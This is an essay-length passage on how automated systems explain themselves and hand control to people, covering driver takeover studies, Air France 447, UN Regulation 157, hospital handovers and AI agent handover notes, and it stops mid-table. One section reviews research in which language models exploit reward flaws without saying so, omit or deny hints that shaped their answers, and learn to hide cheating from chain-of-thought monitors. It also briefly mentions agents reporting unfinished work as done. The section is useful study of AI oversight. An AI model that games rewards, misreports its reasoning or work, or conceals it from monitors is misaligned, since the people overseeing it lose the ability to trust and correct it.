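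Pathfinder had limits that its charts did not show. It assumed that the patient had exactly one of the diseases on its list and that the pathologist had recognized each feature correctly. It also had no information about what the patient wanted. Given a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease, one patient might accept harsh treatment at once, while another might prefer to wait. Heckerman and colleagues therefore proposed that the program recommend only what to observe next, because those recommendations did not depend on the patient's preferences.

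### What a car should explain, and when

A pathologist can take as long as necessary to study a chart, but a car's messages to its driver must be short, so their content matters more. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues had 64 people drive a simulator with automatic braking. Shortly before the car braked, a voice told drivers what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or nothing.

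Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only why drove better, and drivers preferred this kind of message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. Explaining why probably helped more than describing the action partly because drivers can already feel a car braking, whereas "obstacle ahead" gives them something to look for. Since the message drivers liked best was not the safest, messages shouldn't be chosen by preference alone.

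*Look who's talking now* (Du et al., 2019) tested when an automated car should explain its actions. Each of 32 people rode in a simulated car that gave no explanation, explained an action before it, explained it afterwards, or explained it beforehand and asked the person to approve or reject it. People trusted and liked the car more when the explanation came before the action, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. An early explanation lets people check the car's prediction against what happens, while a later one can only account for a surprise they have already had. The results are ratings of an automated ride, so they do not show whether early explanations make anyone safer.

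Both questions arise when the driver has to take control. In *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021), 23 people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove toward a construction zone. Fifteen seconds before the zone, a beep signaled them to take over. Each person tried four versions, in different traffic situations. In two of the versions, a voice also spoke 30 seconds before the zone.

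| Version | 30 seconds before | 15 seconds before | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | – | beep | 3.61 | 6.6 |
| Late explanation | – | beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.5 |
| Advance notice | notice | beep | 1.87 | 2.5 |
| Notice and explanation | notice and explanation | beep | 1.70 | 5.4 |

Participants ranked both versions with an advance notice above both versions without one. Adding an explanation to the notice made no significant difference to the rankings, although 13 of the 23 participants ranked the version with both first. They also did not rank the late explanation significantly above the plain beep. One participant said they understood the beep but then forgot to take over because the explanation distracted them.

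The wording of one late explanation, which has 35 words in its English translation, shows why. It describes a red car that has changed lanes three times, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and only then tells the listener to take over before the construction zone. Spoken at an ordinary 150 words a minute, it would take 14 of the 15 seconds available, and the instruction would begin only after almost 10 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels nearly 200 metres in 14 seconds. Participants heard the explanation in German, so the exact timing would differ.

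A long message takes up time and can also distract the driver. Wiehr and colleagues suggest that drivers may try to confirm what they have heard, which in this case means looking for a red car and judging its driver when they should be putting their hands on the wheel. Eight people complained that even the early explanation took too long or contained too much. Drivers given a short notice could spend that time looking around undisturbed, which may be why the short notice had the lowest average for time pressure.

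These are the preferences of a small group of young people. The pandemic ended the study before it reached its planned 48 participants. It reported no takeover times and does not show that the explanations made anyone slower or less safe. Wiehr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which drivers who got an early explanation of a suitable manoeuvre responded faster and kept further from a collision. A short, early explanation that gives the driver something to do seems to help.

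A car can give an early explanation only for events it can predict. It can use a map or information from other cars to anticipate a construction zone, but it cannot predict half a minute ahead that a nearby driver will run a red light. For a sudden hazard, the best explanation may be two words and the direction a sound comes from, with the rest left until the car is safe.

### Explanations and overreliance

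With more time, people could in principle use an explanation to decide whether the machine is right. Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered questions from a law-school admission test. An AI system about as accurate as they were recommended an answer. Sometimes it also explained the recommendation, for example by highlighting the words in a review that supported it.

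This choice of system matters because if a machine is far more accurate than the person, anything that persuades the person to accept its advice will improve the results, even a meaningless explanation. When the two are about equally accurate, the pair can do better than either alone only if the person accepts the machine's right advice and rejects the wrong.

People benefited from the AI's help, but explanations did not increase that benefit. Explanations made participants more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and these two effects can cancel out. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80. Without explanations, people accept 85% of the right advice and reject 60% of the wrong advice, so they get 68 + 12 = 80 cases right. With explanations, they accept 90% of the right advice but reject only 40% of the wrong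 advice, so they get 72 + 8 = 80 right. They might well feel better informed, but they would accept wrong advice in four more cases than before.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easier. In five experiments, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Checking a bare answer in a large maze means solving the maze, but if the AI draws its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

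Explanations like this reduced overreliance when the maze was hard. They made little difference when it was easy, because people could check the answer without help. Explanations that were hard to read reduced overreliance less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they were paid more for a correct one.

This account fits Bansal's results. Highlighting "delicious" in a beer review shows the evidence the AI used, but the person must still read the whole review to learn whether the writer was being sarcastic. A maze is an unusually favourable case, however, because a route through a wall is plainly wrong. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis or a proposed code change can be checked so mechanically, and a designer may be unable to write one that can.

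### Fluent explanations from language models

Language models can produce an explanation for almost any answer without extra effort from the user, and the explanation is usually well written. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people a model's answers to factual questions and varied what came with them. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, as Bansal had found with an older kind of AI. People relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

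Both exceptions make sense if what matters is whether readers can check the machine's answer. A source gives them somewhere to look, and a contradiction is a fault they can find without knowing the subject. The result is a reason not to edit out a model's conflicting arguments, since that would remove a useful warning.

An explanation's length can also mislead people. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be correct. Their estimates were generally too high, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A long explanation may therefore impress someone reading it on a screen, even though a long message in a car annoys the driver.

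Showing sources has a similar weakness. In their review of how people oversee AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations, or a fluent style, as a sign of accuracy. This does not contradict the experiment by Kim and colleagues, because a link makes a claim easier to check but also reassures people who never open it. Designers could make checking easier by showing the relevant sentence from the source beside each claim.

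People also get more from explanations that they ask for in order to understand something. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations or asked conceptual questions tended to do better than those who had the assistant write the code and moved on. They chose how to work, so more capable or more curious programmers may have asked more questions. But someone who does not understand the code will struggle to judge an explanation of it.

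### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Whether people use an explanation well is a separate question from whether it describes the program's real reasons. Pathfinder's explanations did, because the bars in the chart came from the same probabilities that had selected the question. A language model's explanation is more text from the model, and it can be convincing without describing how the model reached its answer.

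Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reports the factors that determined the output. An explanation can be correct without being faithful, as when a model picks the right answer because someone hinted at it and then presents a valid proof. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text looks like a direct record of how the model reached its answer.

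Hint experiments test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. The experimenters ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. They then ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed the answer, and the experimenters check whether the chain of thought mentions it. If a hint changes 200 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 50 of those cases, the model is faithful 25% of the time on this test. Because a model's answers also vary by chance, careful experimenters correct for changes that would have happened without the hint.

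Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models had not omitted it to save space.

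The researchers also trained models in environments with a flaw that let them earn a high score without doing the task properly. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six environments they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their chains of thought. Some instead wrote an elaborate justification for the wrong answer.

Planted hints are artificial, but similar failures occur without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of questions such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that a bias toward "yes" determined the answer and the argument came afterward. The rate of such cases was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7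 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on. The same Claude model looked very unfaithful when tested with planted hints, so no single percentage describes how faithful its explanations are.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another group at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum, another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. It had learned to add and to explain addition from different evidence, and nothing had forced its explanation to match the method it used.

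### Objections to the hint experiments

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, since no short text can list everything that influenced a large network. They found that many supposedly unfaithful chains were faithful by other tests, and that models mentioned the hint much more often when they could write more. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but the distinction is of little help to a user if the omitted factor decided the answer.

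The hints were also easy to use, since a model can copy an answer suggested by a professor without writing out any working. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the task harder, so that a model could exploit the hint only by working through several steps. Those steps appeared in the chain of thought, where a monitor could read them. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a small bias, which can affect an answer without appearing in the text.

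Two papers from 2026 point in different directions. In the first, *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning*, William Walden tested for denial as well as omission by asking models directly about unusual content in their prompts. Models denied relying on hints that experiments showed they had used, even when the instructions allowed them to use hints. "Lie" may be too strong, because the addition example suggests that a model can lack access to the cause of its own answer. Either way, asking a model whether something influenced its answer is a poor way to find out.

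*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* is more encouraging. Models were much worse at following instructions about how to word their reasoning than instructions about their final answers. A model that cannot easily shape its chain of thought on request should also have difficulty keeping incriminating steps out of it. Training could change that. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalized a model for reasoning that revealed cheating, it learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning.

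### What a user can infer

The models in the 2025 experiments are several generations old, so the measured percentages are a poor guide to current products, but the logic of the tests still applies. If an agent's reasoning shows that it opened the wrong file or assumed the wrong date, the user has found a likely error and should act on it. If nothing in the reasoning looks suspicious, the user has learned much less, because the reasoning may omit the factor that decided the result. Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought, which can leave out more.

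Mitchell and colleagues describe a related shortcut among experienced programmers, who treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan is useful because it gives the user something to compare with the agent's actions, but someone has to make the comparison. (An agent may also report finishing work that it has not done, a separate problem that arises when it hands a task back.)

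A user who needs to know what influenced an agent's decision can do what the experimenters did and change the inputs to see whether the decision changes. Suppose an agent recommends a hotel, citing its price and location, and the booking site had labelled that hotel "recommended". The user can ask for another search with the label removed or the list in a different order. If the choice changes repeatedly, the label or the order probably mattered, whatever reasons the agent gave. A single change is weak evidence, since the agent might have chosen differently anyway. For one hotel booking, it is quicker to compare the prices and the map directly, and this works even if the agent's account of its reasons is wrong.

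## Handing control to a person within seconds

When a car signals its driver to take over on a motorway, the driver may have ten seconds to do so, and the car travels more than a third of a kilometre in that time. By comparison, someone who doubts an agent's choice of hotel can spend ten minutes checking it.

### The steps of a takeover

The car first has to detect that it is approaching a situation it can't handle, such as a stretch without lane markings. It then issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a symbol on the dashboard. The driver looks up, puts down anything they are holding and grasps the wheel. They work out what is happening, decide what to do, and brake or steer. Their steering then takes time to become steady. Some steps overlap, and a driver may brake to gain time before understanding the situation.

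Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. The time budget runs from the request to the moment the car reaches its limit. A driver who takes three seconds of a seven-second budget has four seconds left for the manoeuvre. Takeover time does not include the manoeuvre, which is the difficult part, and does not measure whether the driver did the right thing.

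At 130 km/h, a car covers about 36 metres every second.

| Time | Distance at 130 km/h | What typically happens by then |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 108 m | An average driver in an experiment has started to brake or steer |
| 10 s | 361 m | A car under UN rules may start to stop by itself if nobody has responded |
| 40 s | 1,444 m | Drivers' steering has settled, in one simulator study |

### Quick reactions and poor control

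Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, compared two warning times in a BMW driving simulator. Thirty-two BMW employees sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 120 km/h while they did a visually demanding task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the car issued a takeover request 5 or 7 seconds before it would have reached the crash. Other employees drove the same route by hand, without a warning. The analysis covered 28 people in the automated car and 13 manual drivers.

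| | 5-second warning | 7-second warning |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Time left after braking began | 2.9 s | 3.9 s |
| Average peak acceleration, automated car | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and swerving. Drivers with the shorter warning reacted faster, so they would look better if judged on takeover time alone. But they braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them either stopped completely and unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty in the simulator, but on a real motorway some of them might have hit another car.

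Drivers used roughly half of the extra two seconds to decide and half to carry out the manoeuvre. The extra time to manoeuvre lets them brake less hard. A driver who starts to brake 2.9 seconds before a collision has to slow at about 5.7 m/s² to stop in time, compared with about 4.3 m/s² for one who starts 3.9 seconds before. UN rules class automatic braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

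Even so, the longer warning didn't make up for the time spent away from the task. People who took over with seven seconds' notice still had higher peak accelerations than people who had been driving by hand and had only five seconds. The two automated groups did not differ significantly in peak acceleration, but with about 14 people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the longer warning.

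Steering can also remain unsettled long after the first response. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 37 drivers in a motorway simulator. In one drive the automation switched off every six minutes, and in another it did so when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. For the first ten seconds after either kind of switch-off, drivers made few steering corrections. The number then rose sharply, and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds.

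Merat and colleagues interpret the quiet first ten seconds as a delay before drivers had really resumed the task, rather than as good control. The simulated motorway had only gentle curves, so a car could probably go some way with little steering. "Settled" means only that the measurements had stopped changing much. The study did not compare them with the same people's ordinary driving.

Drivers kept their eyes on the road more steadily when the automation switched off on schedule. When it switched off because they had looked away, their gaze stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds. A car that responds to inattention by giving up control therefore passes the task to the driver at a particularly bad moment. However, by the third time the automation could have switched off, about half of the drivers had learned to keep it on by looking ahead.

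### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its final report of July 2012. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls changed to a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

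One co-pilot announced almost at once that he had the controls, which was an excellent takeover time. The aircraft was close to level flight with suitable thrust, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed was essentially to hold a known pitch and thrust, but he pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It fell for about three and a half minutes and hit the Atlantic, killing everyone on board.

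The crew received many signals but no usable explanation of what had happened. The central display listed several effects of the disagreement between airspeeds, including the loss of the autopilot and the change of control mode, but no message identified the disagreement as the cause. The other co-pilot noticed within seconds that the airspeed readings were gone, but neither pilot connected their loss with the procedure for handling it.

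Other cues were misleading. The flight director's steering cues disappeared and returned several times, and the BEA thought they might have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later, when the measured speed fell very low, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could then set it off again.

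The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and did not understand why, so he too started without the information he needed. The left-hand and standby speed displays had disagreed for just under a minute, but by the time he returned the displayed speeds were no longer the main problem.

On flight 006, the autopilot kept compensating until the aircraft was almost beyond saving. On flight 447, it disconnected while the aircraft was still easy to fly, so an early handover is not enough by itself. A message such as "Airspeed unreliable: hold pitch and thrust" would have given the crew both the cause and the action, but it might still have failed. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The crew also might not have read the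 message, since they did not respond to 54 seconds of stall warning.

### How much takeover times vary

The most comprehensive set of measurements for cars comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time for each of the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. Only five experiments used a real car, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, where a slow response cannot hurt anyone.

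Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiment, which is a fairer way to estimate the effect of a single factor.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
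| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |
| Warning that indicates where the hazard is | almost no change |

The results for closed eyes and for sound or vibration come from five or fewer studies each. The effect of a longer time budget is partly a matter of choice, since drivers may use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast people can take over from how fast they are motivated to. A short takeover time may simply mean that the situation was dangerous.

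Many of the average takeover times reflect the benefit of practice, because in 92 of the 129 studies the same people took part in more than one condition. These averages include drivers who had taken over only a few minutes earlier, whereas a driver on the road may not have seen a takeover request for months. Some averages also leave out people who never responded, because they had no takeover time to record.

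*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without time pressure, such as a driver would make before leaving a motorway. Twenty-six people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it asked them to take over. Those who were reading took longer to respond, and their times varied more. According to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, the times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at 70 mph. In that time the car would travel between 60 and 800 metres.

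The experiment shows how much drivers' response times vary when a request to take control conveys no urgency, so a designer cannot assume that everyone will respond promptly to such a request. It doesn't show that people need 25.7 seconds. The driver who took that long might have taken over in five if the car had been heading for an obstacle.

Newer evidence has not reduced this spread to a single reliable number. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles published from 2010 onwards and reports that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. In one set of 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, each manufacturer's average fell between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Such records are useful because they come from real cars, but they do not show how an ordinary owner watching a film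 would respond.

### Why an average is the wrong basis for a limit

Takeover times have a long tail on the slow side, with some people taking several times the average. A time budget equal to the average would therefore be too short for a large share of drivers, and even those who met it would have no time left to complete the manoeuvre.

Suppose two groups of drivers both take three seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5 seconds in the first group and three seconds in the second. If response times in both groups follow a log-normal distribution, a common choice for data with a long upper tail, the number of drivers who have not yet responded is as follows.

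| Time since the request | Still not responding, of 1,000 (narrow spread) | Still not responding, of 1,000 (wide spread) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 407 | 339 |
| 5 s | 94 | 152 |
| 7 s | 21 | 76 |
| 10 s | 3 | 31 |

The two groups have the same average, but after ten seconds the second has about ten times as many drivers who have not responded. At three seconds, it has fewer. These numbers are invented, and the real tail could be worse than any smooth curve would predict, because a driver who is asleep or has had a stroke differs from an alert one in more than speed. Zhang and colleagues also note that crashes depend on the extreme cases, and say that their analysis cannot be used to recommend a safe time budget.

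Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long the particular driver will take and then add a buffer:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

In the studies compared, the recommended time budgets exceeded the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds by an average of six seconds. The total of almost nine seconds summarises researchers' recommendations, which were based on different standards of success, and is not a measured safety threshold.

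A prediction would be useful when the car detects something relevant, such as a phone in the driver's hand. But the buffer has to cover errors in the prediction, which matter most when a driver who looked ready is not. Liang and colleagues also argue against simply giving drivers as much time as possible. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm, and one study cited in the paper found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

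### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed without the driver having to supervise. The systems may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2022 to raise the limit to 130 km/h, and the change took effect in January 2023.

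The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit on the car's route, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before that point even if the driver does nothing. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to a fault that prevents the system from meeting the rules.

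The car keeps driving during the demand. If nobody responds, it performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the least dangerous place it can reach. The table shows how this could go at 130 km/h if the car holds its speed for the first ten seconds.

| Time since the demand | What the car does | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Alerts the driver and suspends films or other non-driving activities on its built-in screens | 0 m |
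| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning stronger | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts the minimum-risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Comes to a standstill, braking at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² during this manoeuvre. At 2 m/s², it would need about 690 metres in total. It may start the manoeuvre immediately if it has a severe fault, so the ten seconds are not guaranteed. Once the car has stopped, the system switches off, and the driver cannot use it again until they restart the car.

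Ten seconds is longer than the warnings that Gold and colleagues tested, but the two intervals serve different purposes. In their experiment, the driver had to avoid a crash. Under the regulation, the driver is supposed to take over so that the journey can continue. The car must still respond to sudden hazards itself, even during a transition demand, with emergency braking if necessary, and it can do so only if it detects them.

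The regulation also tries to prevent a handover to someone who isn't ready. If the driver just takes hold of the wheel after a demand to take over, the system may switch off only if it also confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or have turned their head toward the driving task. Before any demand, it has to monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and deliberate movement. But a driver can take control at any time by steering, or by braking while holding the wheel, even if they barely understand the situation.

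After a driver takes over, the car must not switch automatically to a lesser system that continues to steer or control the speed. This removes one source of mode confusion, because the driver doesn't have to work out which tasks the car is still doing. The regulation does permit steering support that fades gradually, but it doesn't require the car to wait until the driver's steering has settled, which took 35 to 40 seconds in the study by Merat and colleagues.

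### Cars with these systems

Few car makers have sold a car that lets the driver stop watching the road. Honda leased a small number of Legend saloons with such a system in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022 for its S-Class and the electric EQS, first at up to 60 km/h and later at up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with a system for the 7 Series that worked at up to 60 km/h. None of these systems used the 130 km/h that the UN now allows. During a ten-second transition demand, a car travels 264 metres at 95 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h.

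Buyers in late 2026 may not be able to order the systems from these launches, because manufacturers offer them only in certain countries and can drop them when they update a model. Mercedes, for example, introduced its revised S-Class in early 2026 without Drive Pilot and promoted a level 2 system instead. Many more cars have level 2 systems, including some that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The ten-second transition demand in Regulation 157 does not apply to level 2 systems, and their drivers have to be ready to take over at every moment.

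### Comparing the remedies

Earlier warnings have the most direct experimental support, up to a point. iMotions, a company that sells research software, summarises an experiment in which people watched a video while the car drove. Few of those given two seconds to take over got past the hazard safely, but most of those given five or eight seconds did. Together with the results of Gold and colleagues, this suggests that a couple of seconds is clearly too little and that some problems remain at seven. But a car can't warn of a problem before detecting it, and giving seven seconds' warning at 130 km/h requires recognising the problem 253 metres away. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles priority over new kinds of alert.

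A staged warning starts gently and becomes more urgent. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a 2025 simulator study of drivers who had been allowed to sleep, used a 30-second staged warning. The car raised the reclined seat, told the driver to take over and repeated a tone every five seconds. The tone became continuous for the last five seconds, and then the car stopped. This gives slow drivers more time without making the first alert frightening. The driving simulator study by Wiehr and colleagues found that people preferred an advance notice, but it reported no takeover times, so the case for staging the warning is weaker than the case for giving drivers more time.

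Practice and free hands may help drivers as much as a better alarm. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, and about 1.3 seconds slower when they were using a handheld device. Regulation 157 requires the car to suspend a film on its own screen, but the car cannot be made to suspend one on a phone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices when they might have to take over urgently, and that a mounted display could be safer.

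The evidence for directing drivers' eyes to the hazard is mixed. Warnings that showed where the hazard was made almost no difference to average takeover time. They could still improve how drivers respond after taking over, for example by stopping them from swerving toward another car, but Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis did not measure this. Most of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo experiments were already looking at the road, so such a warning might not have helped them.

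There is a good reason to fade out the car's steering support gradually, but little direct evidence that it helps. In the study by Merat and colleagues, drivers made a burst of steering corrections starting ten seconds after the switch-off, which suggests that support would be most useful then. The support would therefore have to last well beyond the driver's first touch of the wheel. It also requires a car that can still steer correctly, and a car that has lost the lane markings may not be able to.

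If a driver never responds, the only remedy is a car that can stop safely by itself. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, a 2024 study, cites two groups of researchers who found that drivers in some situations had almost no chance of regaining stable control. Both groups recommended that the car stop in those cases without asking the driver. The study also cites an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid a collision. A takeover request is little use to such drivers, but an experiment that measured only time to first action would count them as having taken over.

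Stopping has its own risks. Regulation 157 allows a car to stop in its lane if it can't reach anywhere better, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard for everyone behind it. A gentle stop with hazard lights is still likely to be safer than continuing with nobody in control, but it is much better on a hard shoulder. A car that can change lanes safely during the manoeuvre therefore has a considerable advantage. (Who is responsible if someone crashes after a takeover request is a separate, legal question.)

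Both the warning and the stop also depend on the car detecting its limits in time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of real cars in situations their steering systems could not handle. Two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane. At 130 km/h, a car travels 18 metres in half a second, and an average driver in the simulator experiments would have needed another two seconds to start steering.

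## Handing over unfinished work between people and AI agents

A driver who takes over from a car can see the road, but someone who takes over from an AI agent may find the results of its work scattered across an inbox, a bank account and several websites. The person usually has more time than a driver, though, so the agent can write a handover note for them to read before they do anything.

### What the next person needs to know

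Suppose an agent is booking a conference trip to Lisbon, and its user stops it after twenty minutes. The agent leaves a note: "Flights are booked and the hotel is nearly done. There was a problem with the airport transfer. You just need to finish paying for the hotel." A user who follows this advice may pay twice, because the agent had already submitted the payment when the hotel's website froze. The table shows a better note.

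| What the successor needs | In the note |
|---|---|
| The goal | Three nights in Lisbon from 10 May, within walking distance of the conference, for at most €900 in total |
| What is done | Return flights, €310. The airline's confirmation is in your inbox |
| What is half done | Hotel, €420. Card payment submitted at 14:32, but the page froze and no confirmation has arrived |
| What failed | Airport transfer, €35. The site rejected the card twice, so there is no booking |
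| What is uncertain | Whether the hotel has the booking and has charged the card |
| What cannot be undone | The flights are non-refundable |
| The next step | Ask the hotel whether it has the booking before paying again. The room rate expires at 18:00 |

Both notes cover the flights, the hotel and the transfer, but "nearly done" leaves out the most important fact, that nobody knows whether the payment went through. The better note also includes the location of the airline's confirmation, so the user can check the flights without trusting the agent. The first line of that note matters because whoever takes over may be a colleague or another agent who never saw the original request.

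A complete log of the agent's clicks would contain most of these facts, but the user would have to find them and work out what they meant. In Endsley's terms, a list of finished and unfinished items supports only perception. The user must also understand that the frozen page makes a second payment risky and anticipate that the room rate will expire.

### Structured handovers in hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence that structured handovers help, because doctors hand over patients at every change of shift. I-PASS, a checklist for these handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the synthesis, the incoming doctor restates the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct misunderstandings.

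Amy Starmer, Nancy Spector and colleagues (2014) tested a programme based on this checklist in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*. They compared errors in 10,740 admissions before and after the programme began at nine hospitals that train paediatricians.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm to patients | 4.7 | 3.3 |
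| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The first two rates fell significantly, by 23% and 30%, but the third did not. This fits the idea that better communication caused the improvement, since a clearer handover can't prevent unavoidable harm. Spoken handovers took about as long as before, roughly two and a half minutes per patient.

Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, but the study had no comparison group without the programme, so other changes over the same period may have contributed. The programme also included training and observation with feedback, so the results do not show what the checklist would achieve alone. An AI agent can easily fill in every heading of a form, so the part most worth copying may be the receiver's restatement of the handover. Before acting, an agent that takes over a task could state what it believes remains to be done.

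### Combining a log with a worker's account

A structured form still depends on what the outgoing worker remembers. A computer log does not rely on memory, but it covers only what software can detect. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that combines the two.

They tested it with 13 students, who each played a ten-minute game set in a simplified hospital. The players fetched items and carried messages for five patients in different rooms, and a two-minute memory puzzle interrupted them halfway through. Nobody could finish all the tasks. At the end, each player had five minutes to write a note for a successor who knew nothing about the game. The log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so only the player knew what the patients had asked for.

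Suppose the log places a patient called Lily in room 1, but the player's note places her in room 2 and mentions someone in the west hall waiting for a message. The program works through five steps.

| Step | What the program does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
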